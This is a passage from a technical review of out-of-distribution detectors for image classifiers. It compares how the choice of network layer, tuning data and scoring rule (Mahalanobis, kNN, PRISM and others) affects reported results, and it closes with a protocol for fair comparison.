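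| Mahalanobis++ at each layer, scores averaged | 90.12 | 32.06 |
| One Mahalanobis score on the joined layers | 92.81 | 24.84 |
| PRISM | 93.47 | 23.65 |
| PRISM without scaling each layer to length 1 | 87.87 | 36.82 |

Averaging the scores of several layers gained 1.8 points of AUROC over the penultimate layer. Joining the features into one vector before scoring gained another 2.7 points, probably because the covariance then includes relations between layers. An input whose early and late features are each ordinary but rarely occur together can stand out only in the joined vector. Combining two terms in PRISM added only 0.7 points, so most of its advantage comes from using several layers and joining their features.

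Scaling each layer mattered more than the final scoring rule. Without scaling, PRISM did worse than Mahalanobis++ applied to the penultimate layer, perhaps because layers with large activations dominated the principal components.

The two terms also contribute differently by domain. On the medical tasks, the remainder term alone had an AUROC of 95.72%, higher than PRISM's 94.86%. On ImageNet-1k it reached only 76.39%, while the Mahalanobis term alone reached 89.94%. Average AUROC varied only between 93.04% and 93.50% for settings from 128 to 768 principal components.

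#### How far to trust the comparison

Krumpl and colleagues tested their own detector, PRISM, and independent researchers have not yet repeated the full comparison. They used one PRISM configuration throughout but tuned many of the other methods on each benchmark, trying eleven values of $k$ for kNN, so PRISM's lead is less likely to come from favourable tuning.

Two of PRISM's three authors are affiliated with KESTRELEYE, a company that also provided resources for *ICONIC-444*. Independent confirmation is therefore most important for the industrial results, though PRISM's industrial average with a ResNet-18 was 96.56%, below the 97.55% of GRAM, a detector based on correlations between channels at many layers. GRAM reached only 36.46% on PhaKIR, so using many layers doesn't guarantee good results in every domain.

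Across 140 combinations of ID and OOD data, PRISM had the best average rank, 3.04, followed by GRAM with 6.29. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated the 140 results as independent. Many of them share a network or an OOD dataset, so the test understates the uncertainty.

### Averaging similarities to class means

A simpler detector has a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, use the last three stages of a convolutional network. At each stage, they scale the averaged features to length 1 and compute a mean for each class, which they call a prototype. With $p_{\ell,c}$ for the prototype of class $c$ at stage $\ell$, also scaled to length 1, the anomaly score is

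$$s(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\ell}\max_c\,\hat z_\ell(x)^\top p_{\ell,c}$$

An input scores as familiar if its features point in nearly the same direction as some class's prototype at all three stages. The class can differ from stage to stage, so an input that resembles a dog at one stage and a lorry at another can still score as familiar.

Using three stages gave better average results than the last stage alone for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Equal weights worked better than favouring the earliest, middle or last of the three stages. Equal weights are useful because they need no OOD data, although Gul and colleagues compared the weighting schemes on the test results.

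The detector did much worse on near-OOD data. With a DenseNet-100 trained on CIFAR-100, it had an AUROC of 96.33% on house numbers but only 67.57% on CIFAR-10, where the network's plain softmax confidence reached 75.72%. The detector's two AUROCs average 81.95%, although the paper gives the average as 88.90%. Three of the competing detectors had higher averages when calculated the same way.

Gul and colleagues also describe their method as having the best average on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, which is true for FPR95 (43.02%) but not for AUROC, where it scored 87.00% and LaREx scored 88.99%. LaREx adds random noise inside the network and fits either a KDE or a Gaussian to a measure of the resulting uncertainty. It is the closest thing to a KDE detector in this comparison, but the results don't show which version Gul and colleagues used.

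### Choosing a layer from ID data alone

Anyone building a detector on a single layer needs a way to rank layers without OOD examples. The entropy criterion of Meza De la Jara and colleagues is one option, but in their tests it did little better on average than picking layers at random. Another approach is to alter ID images and choose the layer that best separates the altered images from the originals.

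Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, apply this idea to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Their score measures how strongly a layer's features respond to small changes in the input. They select the layer as follows:

1. Set aside some ID images and make copies turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees or flipped upside down.
2. Compute the score of every original and every copy at each candidate layer, for several levels of added noise.
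3. Calculate the AUROC for separating the copies from the originals.
4. Choose the layer with the highest average AUROC.

The same procedure would work with Mahalanobis, kNN or KDE scores, but its success depends on whether rotated images resemble the OOD data. Rotated microscope images of cells, unlike rotated photographs of streets, don't look unusual, so on such data the AUROC would be close to 50% at every layer and the ranking of layers would mean little. Rotation also leaves colours and most textures unchanged, so the procedure could favour layers that respond to the arrangement of objects over layers that are sensitive to a change of scanner.

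Other methods cut ID images into tiles and shuffle the tiles. According to Gul and colleagues, one of these methods estimates how much information passes from each block to the next and picks the block where this differs most between original and shuffled images. Another, FeatNorm, uses shuffled images to choose a block and then scores new inputs by the length of their feature vectors.

In the tests by Krumpl and colleagues, FeatNorm's average AUROC was 93.32% on CIFAR-10, but only 54.63% on the medical tasks and 35.99% on the industrial ones. The industrial failure may not be due to its choice of block. On the extreme industrial data its AUROC was 2.45%, so the chosen block separated the ID and OOD images almost perfectly, but FeatNorm scored the OOD images as more familiar. Although the shuffled images had led to a usable block, the assumption that OOD inputs have shorter vectors was wrong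 for these data.

The direction of a score is also a problem for research that uses an oracle layer. Guglielmo and Masana found that some of the best-performing layers gave OOD images lower energy than ID images, the opposite of what the energy score assumes. They reported the result for whichever direction was correct. On this basis, the oracle layer raised the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 87.58% to 90.25%, and the far-OOD AUROC from 91.21% to 96.00%. Achieving these results in deployment would require knowing both the best layer and the correct direction.

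They also found that the best layers for detecting images of unfamiliar classes tended to be late in the network, while early layers seemed promising for blurred or otherwise corrupted images. The pattern was too inconsistent for them to derive a simple rule for choosing a layer.

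## Why choosing a layer makes comparisons unfair

A detector can outperform others because it uses a better layer, even if its scoring rule is no better. Researchers may then credit a new score with a gain that came from the layer. They may also pick the layer using the OOD test data, or tune it on data that closely resemble the test data. They may search for the best layer for one detector and leave the others at the penultimate layer. Two studies may also use the same layer name for different features.

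### The best of several noisy measurements

An AUROC measured on a limited number of images is an estimate, and the highest of several estimates is usually one with a lucky error. Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.80 at all 12 layers of a network, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of 12 independent standard normal values averages about 1.63, so the best observed layer will have an average AUROC of

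$$0.80 + 1.63 \times 0.01 \approx 0.816$$

With four layers, the factor is 1.03 and the average is 0.810. Searching over 12 layers appears to gain 1.6 points, even though no layer is better than any other. A competing method tested at only one layer does not get this apparent gain.

A common approximation gives a standard deviation of about 0.01 for 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images at this AUROC. With 10,000 of each, it falls to about 0.003, and the bias from 12 layers falls to half a point. With only 22 OOD images, as in Anthony and colleagues' red-ink test, the standard deviation would be between 0.05 and 0.06.

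Real layers don't have independent errors. Every layer processes the same test images, and neighbouring layers compute similar features, so a batch of unusually easy OOD images raises the AUROC at all of them. An error that all layers share can't affect which one comes out on top. If the errors at any two layers have correlation $\rho$, the bias is

$$m_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each error and $m_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ independent standard normal values. With 12 layers, $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the bias falls from 1.6 points to 0.5. But a search over 66 layers with 22 OOD images would still add about 4 points at the same correlation.

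Measuring the AUROC on fresh samples removes this bias. If researchers choose the layer on half of the ID and OOD images and report the AUROC on the other half, the errors in the second half can't have influenced the choice. In the example, the average AUROC is then 0.80 again.

### Fresh images from the same dataset

Splitting one OOD dataset in this way doesn't show that the chosen layer will work on another dataset. Suppose researchers choose a layer using 500 X-rays with grey squares and test it on 500 more. The result is an unbiased estimate of performance on grey squares, but Anthony and Kamnitsas found that white rings were easiest to detect at a different depth.

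The rules of OpenOOD, a shared set of benchmarks for image classifiers, deal with part of this problem. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, point out that several earlier studies, including Lee and colleagues' paper on the Mahalanobis score, chose settings on test samples. Their own protocol works as follows:

1. Set aside some ID test images for validation: 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 5,000 for ImageNet.
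2. Set aside OOD validation images from classes that don't appear in the OOD test data.
3. Try each detector's possible settings on these images and keep the one with the highest AUROC.
4. Run the final test with that setting.

The protocol covers hyperparameters in general, so a researcher could use it to choose the layer too. However, while its rules prevent the validation and test sets from sharing images or classes, they allow both to come from the same dataset. For the CIFAR datasets, the validation set has 1,000 images from 20 TinyImageNet classes, and the other TinyImageNet classes are a test set. For ImageNet, it has 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a collection of photographs that also supplies a test set.

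The two validation sets also differ in difficulty. OpenOOD counts TinyImageNet as near-OOD for CIFAR and OpenImage-O as far-OOD for ImageNet. A layer search under these rules would use only near-OOD examples for CIFAR and only far-OOD examples for ImageNet. This could matter a lot, because several multi-layer detectors improved on far-OOD data while getting worse on near-OOD data.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far groups by how well existing detectors performed on them. If most of those detectors used a network's last layers, being near-OOD partly means being hard to detect from the last layers. An early-layer detector might then look better on near-OOD data than it would if the groups were based on image content.

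### Results depend on the tuning data

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) criticise relying on any particular tuning set. They tuned several detectors on different OOD datasets from OpenOOD, using a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18. The same detector's FPR95 varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of detectors could change. They varied settings such as thresholds rather than layers, but the layer weights in Lee and colleagues' weighted sum also depend on the validation data.

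Artificial OOD data can be a poor substitute for real OOD data. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Mondal and colleagues chose the number of neighbours $k$ for kNN using images of pure random noise. The detector's AUROC on iNaturalist was 63.79%, compared with 85.99% when they chose $k$ by a method that uses only the training data. Random noise may be so easy to detect that almost any $k$ separates it from photographs, which would make the choice of $k$ nearly arbitrary. The choice of layer could also be nearly arbitrary if the tuning data are too easy to detect.

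Their alternative treats some of the training classes as if they were unfamiliar:

1. Remove a few randomly chosen classes and train a new copy of the network on the rest.
2. Measure how well each setting of the detector separates the removed classes from the remaining ones.
3. Repeat with other random choices of classes and average the results.
4. Use the best setting on the original network.

This method could be used to choose both a layer and $k$, because the copies have the same architecture as the original. The main drawback is having to train the copies. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet, partly because they also searched for the best number of classes to remove.

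They compared five detectors tuned in this way with the same detectors tuned on OpenOOD's validation data, and described the results as generally comparable. That description is accurate for kNN, whose AUROC never differed by more than 1.7 points. But a detector with seven settings lost 3.4 points on far-OOD data for ImageNet, falling from 95.27% to 91.90%.

On both ImageNet and its 200-class subset, tuning on OpenOOD's validation data gave better far-OOD results than tuning on held-out classes for all five detectors. Held-out classes gave better near-OOD results in eight of the ten combinations of detector and dataset. We would expect this if tuning works best on OOD data that resemble the tuning data, although many of the differences are tiny.

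Holding out classes therefore avoids the need for OOD examples, but the held-out classes are still one kind of OOD data. They come from the same photographs as the other classes, so they provide little evidence of which layer would detect a new scanner or a pacemaker. The method also doesn't work for a network with only two classes, like the X-ray classifiers of Anthony and Kamnitsas, because removing one leaves nothing to classify.

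### Giving one detector more choices

A comparison can be unfair even when all detectors use the same test data, if some have more settings to choose from. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this can matter by comparing four detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets with a ResNet-34. The detectors were maximum softmax probability, the Mahalanobis score, ODIN and POD. ODIN rescales the class outputs and slightly alters the input before computing softmax confidence. POD averages the squared Euclidean distance to 20 stored images of each class and keeps the lowest average.

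Tajwar and colleagues did not use Lee and colleagues' weighted sum of layers, because choosing its weights properly requires OOD examples. They used the penultimate layer for Mahalanobis and fixed all other settings in advance. In a second comparison, they let ODIN and Mahalanobis use whichever settings worked best on each test pair, while the other two detectors had nothing to tune. ODIN could use any of 44 combinations of settings, and Mahalanobis could use any of 11 values of one setting, the size of a small change to the input.

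The table gives the number of pairs, out of 16, on which Mahalanobis had the higher AUROC.

| Rival | All training data, fixed settings | All training data, best settings | 10% of training data, fixed settings | 10% of training data, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 14 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| ODIN | 12 | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| POD | 12 | 13 | 6 | 10 |

Choosing the best settings made little difference with all the training data, but with 10% of the data, a search over 11 values of a single setting took Mahalanobis from losing to softmax confidence and POD on most pairs to beating both on most pairs. Searching over layers for only one detector could have the same effect. On chest X-rays, for example, the oracle layer improved the Mahalanobis score by 17 to 21 points, so any other detector left at the last hidden layer would have been at a large disadvantage.

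The exact counts should be read with some caution because six of the 16 pairs use resized copies of TinyImageNet or LSUN. Zhang and colleagues exclude these copies from OpenOOD because obvious artefacts make them too easy to detect.

### The same layer for everyone

Using the same layer for every detector avoids an unequal search, but it can still favour the detector that suits that layer. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested detectors on gradual changes in people's age, the year of a text and the brightness of an X-ray. Like the work of Tajwar and colleagues, it used no weights tuned on OOD data. Its main comparison uses only the penultimate layer for Mahalanobis and GRAM, the detector based on correlations between channels. An appendix adds versions that use all layers, with equal weights for the Mahalanobis scores.

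One of their networks learned to recognise gender from the faces of 26-year-olds, and the most extreme OOD images were faces of one-year-olds. At the penultimate layer, Mahalanobis and GRAM were both close to chance, with AUROCs of 51.2% and 52.9%. Using all layers raised Mahalanobis to 65.8% and GRAM to 80.3%, nearly the same as softmax confidence (80.7%). GRAM was much better with the layers it was designed to use, but the main comparison makes the two distance-based detectors look equally poor.

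Park and colleagues say they chose the penultimate layer to be fair, because they had developed their own method by analysing features there. But the shared layer was therefore the one their method was designed for. Testing each detector both at a shared layer and at a layer chosen for it by the same rule avoids having to decide which is fairer.

#### Separating the layer from the method

Their results also show how to separate the effect of a new method from the effect of the layers it uses. The method trains the network so that the classes lie further apart and the features vary in more directions. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score on the one-year-olds' faces.

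| Training | Penultimate layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.2 | 65.8 |
| New method | 90.3 | 91.5 |

Using all layers gained 14.6 points with ordinary training but only 1.2 with the new method. The new method gained 39.1 points at the penultimate layer, so most of the improvement here came from the method. Readers could not have known this if Park and colleagues had compared only the first and last of these four results. On book reviews from 2014, using all layers made almost no difference to the ordinary network's result (76.5% against 76.8%), so the extra layers that helped on the face images don't help on all data.

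To evaluate a new scoring rule, both the old and new scores should be tested at both the old and new layers. In Krumpl and colleagues' ablation of PRISM, for example, using only the Mahalanobis term on the joined layers accounted for 3.8 of the 5.1 points that PRISM gained over Mahalanobis++ at the penultimate layer.

### One layer name, different features

The meaning of "penultimate layer" varies between papers. Tajwar and colleagues use the term in their main text, but in their appendix they specify the second-to-last residual block. A ResNet's penultimate features usually come from the last block. Park and colleagues added a 128-unit layer after the pooled output of a ResNet-18, so their penultimate layer has 128 features instead of the usual 512.

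Even with the same layer and kind of network, two versions of the same score can give very different results. Zhang et al. and Krumpl et al. both tested kNN and Mahalanobis with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using OpenOOD's groups of OOD data. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Score and OOD group | Zhang and colleagues | Krumpl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| kNN, near | 71.10 | 70.6 |
| kNN, far | 90.18 | 88.7 |
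| Mahalanobis, near | 55.44 | 76.5 |
| Mahalanobis, far | 74.25 | 93.7 |

The two teams' kNN results are close, which suggests that their networks and images were much the same. Their Mahalanobis results differ by about 20 points, as much as the gain from the oracle layer on chest X-rays. Most likely, the teams computed the Mahalanobis score differently, for example in how they estimated or inverted the covariance matrix. On CIFAR-100, however, their Mahalanobis results agree to within 0.2 points.

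Such a difference alone can reverse a comparison. In the 2023 results, kNN beats Mahalanobis by about 16 points on both groups, while in the 2026 results Mahalanobis beats kNN by 5 to 6 points. A paper that copies one detector's result from an earlier study and computes its own for another could report a gain unrelated to the layer or the scoring rule. Running every detector on the same stored features would rule out differences in the features, and publishing the code would help others find differences in how the scores are computed.

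### When tuning on OOD data is legitimate

Tuning on OOD data is reasonable when a developer knows what OOD inputs to expect and has representative examples, because ignoring those examples would make the detector worse. A food factory may know which foreign objects can fall onto its production line and can photograph them. A hospital that is about to replace a scanner can collect scans from the new one before relying on the detector.

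Krumpl and colleagues accept this point even though they designed PRISM to avoid using OOD data. They say that a weighted combination of layers can benefit from representative examples but may work only for data like those examples. This is consistent with the results, since the weighted sum succeeded on PhaKIR and failed on ImageNet.

Tajwar and colleagues also argue that OOD detection in general is too broad a problem, and that researchers should study narrower versions in which detectors behave more consistently. One version they suggest allows access to some OOD examples. Their experiment with tuned hyperparameters is weak evidence that this access makes detectors more consistent, because they tuned on the same dataset pairs they tested, and the ranking of Mahalanobis and ODIN still reversed when the amount of training data changed.

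When OOD examples are available, a fair comparison gives the same ones to every detector and lets each use them to choose its layer. The test should use a later batch of the expected kind of OOD data, plus other kinds to show how much the tuning worsens their detection. The comparison should also include an ordinary classifier trained to separate the examples from ID data, since with enough examples this may work better than any distance score. Such a comparison measures how well detectors find a known problem, so its results don't belong in the same table as those of detectors that had no OOD examples.

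### Measuring whether two detectors flag the same inputs

AUROC and FPR95 can't show whether two layers detect the same images. To find out, researchers need to set a threshold for each layer's detector and compare the two detectors' decisions on each image. Both thresholds should accept the same share of ID images, such as 95%, and should be set using ID images outside the training and test data.

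This choice needs stating because FPR95 has two definitions. Krumpl and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs and report the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so they set the threshold to flag 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs that it also flags. In the earlier AUROC example, accepting 95% of the 20 ID inputs gave an FPR95 of 60%. Flagging at least 95% of the five OOD inputs would mean flagging all of them, which puts the threshold at their lowest score, 10.5. Ten ID inputs score higher, so the FPR95 would be 50%. The second threshold also depends on the OOD data, so a deployed system couldn't set it in advance.

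Once the thresholds are fixed, a simple measure of overlap is the number of inputs that both detectors flag, divided by the number that at least one flags:

$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of OOD inputs that the two detectors flag. The measure runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets, but it is hard to interpret when both detectors flag almost everything. If each flags 90 of 100 inputs and their errors are independent, both will flag about 81, so $J$ will be $81/99 \approx 0.82$. The same formula gives only $1/19 \approx 0.05$ for the inputs they miss.

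Cohen's kappa avoids this problem by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is the share of OOD inputs on which both detectors make the same decision. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the agreement expected from independent detectors with the same flagging rates. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical decisions.

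For example, suppose an early-layer and a late-layer detector each miss 30 of 100 OOD inputs, and 20 of those misses are shared. The detectors agree on 80 inputs, the 60 that both flag and the 20 that both miss. Chance agreement is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, so kappa is $(0.80-0.58)/0.42 = 0.52$. Flagging an input when either detector flags it would catch 80 inputs, compared with 70 for each detector alone.

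Those ten extra detections may come with extra false alarms, because the pair can flag up to 10% of ID inputs instead of 5%. To measure the real benefit, researchers should tighten both thresholds until the pair flags 5% of ID inputs in total and then count the detections again.

Even at the same layer, a detector can also flag different inputs in two training runs of the same network. Measuring agreement between layers therefore requires a baseline, such as the kappa between the detector's decisions at the same layer in two separately trained networks. If the kappa between different layers of one network is lower than this, the choice of layer affects the detector's decisions more than random variation in training does.

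### A protocol for comparing detectors across layers

A fair comparison could follow these steps:

1. **Fix the features in advance.** List the exact module, the pooling and the number of features for each layer. A simple set is the output of every stage in a convolutional network, or evenly spaced blocks in a transformer, as Krumpl and colleagues used for PRISM. Save the features once and give every detector the same files.
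2. **Run every detector at every layer.** Test each score with and without scaling the vectors to length 1, since this can matter as much as the scoring rule. Report how many values of $k$, bandwidth or other settings each detector could use at each layer.
3. **Choose layers with one rule that uses only ID data.** The rule should choose the other settings too, and should be the same for every detector. Held-out classes suit networks with many classes, while altered ID images are an option for networks with few. If the rule's validation AUROC is close to 50% or 100% at every layer, it can't tell the layers apart, and the default layer is the safer choice.
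4. **Hold out whole OOD datasets.** Researchers who develop a selection rule will be tempted to adjust it after seeing the test results. They should use some OOD datasets for development and keep others, from different sources, for a single final test. The final datasets should include unseen classes, new equipment and small artefacts, because these may favour different depths.
5. **Report the default, selected and oracle layers.** The gap between the default and the selected layer is the gain that a deployed system could achieve. The gap between the selected and the oracle layer is an optimistic estimate of what a better selection rule could add.
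6. **Compare individual decisions at a common threshold.** Accept 95% of held-out ID images with every detector, then measure the overlap between layers and between detectors.
7. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Train several networks, and recompute the differences between detectors on random resamples of the test images. Using the same resamples for every detector cancels much of the error they share.

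Comparisons need separate results for each OOD dataset, because an average can hide a complete reversal in the detectors' ranking. Tajwar and colleagues constructed two toy datasets to show this. On the first, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 100% and softmax confidence had 0%; on the second, they had 32.5% and 100% respectively. Both detectors used the same two input features, so the choice of layer did not cause the reversal.

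The blank table below covers one OOD dataset and a convolutional network with four stages, where the pooled output of stage 4 is the default layer. The first four columns of results and the oracle column are for AUROC. The "selected" column is for both the selected layer and its AUROC, and the last three columns refer to that layer. A matching table for the ID test images would show how many false alarms each detector raises and how much those false alarms overlap.

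| Detector | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (default) | Selected from ID data | Oracle | FPR95 | Kappa with own default layer | Kappa with plain Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, raw vectors | | | | | | | | | |
| Mahalanobis, length 1 | | | | | | | | | |
| kNN, raw vectors | | | | | | | | | |
| kNN, length 1 | | | | | | | | | |
| KDE, raw vectors | | | | | | | | | |
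| KDE, length 1 | | | | | | | | | |
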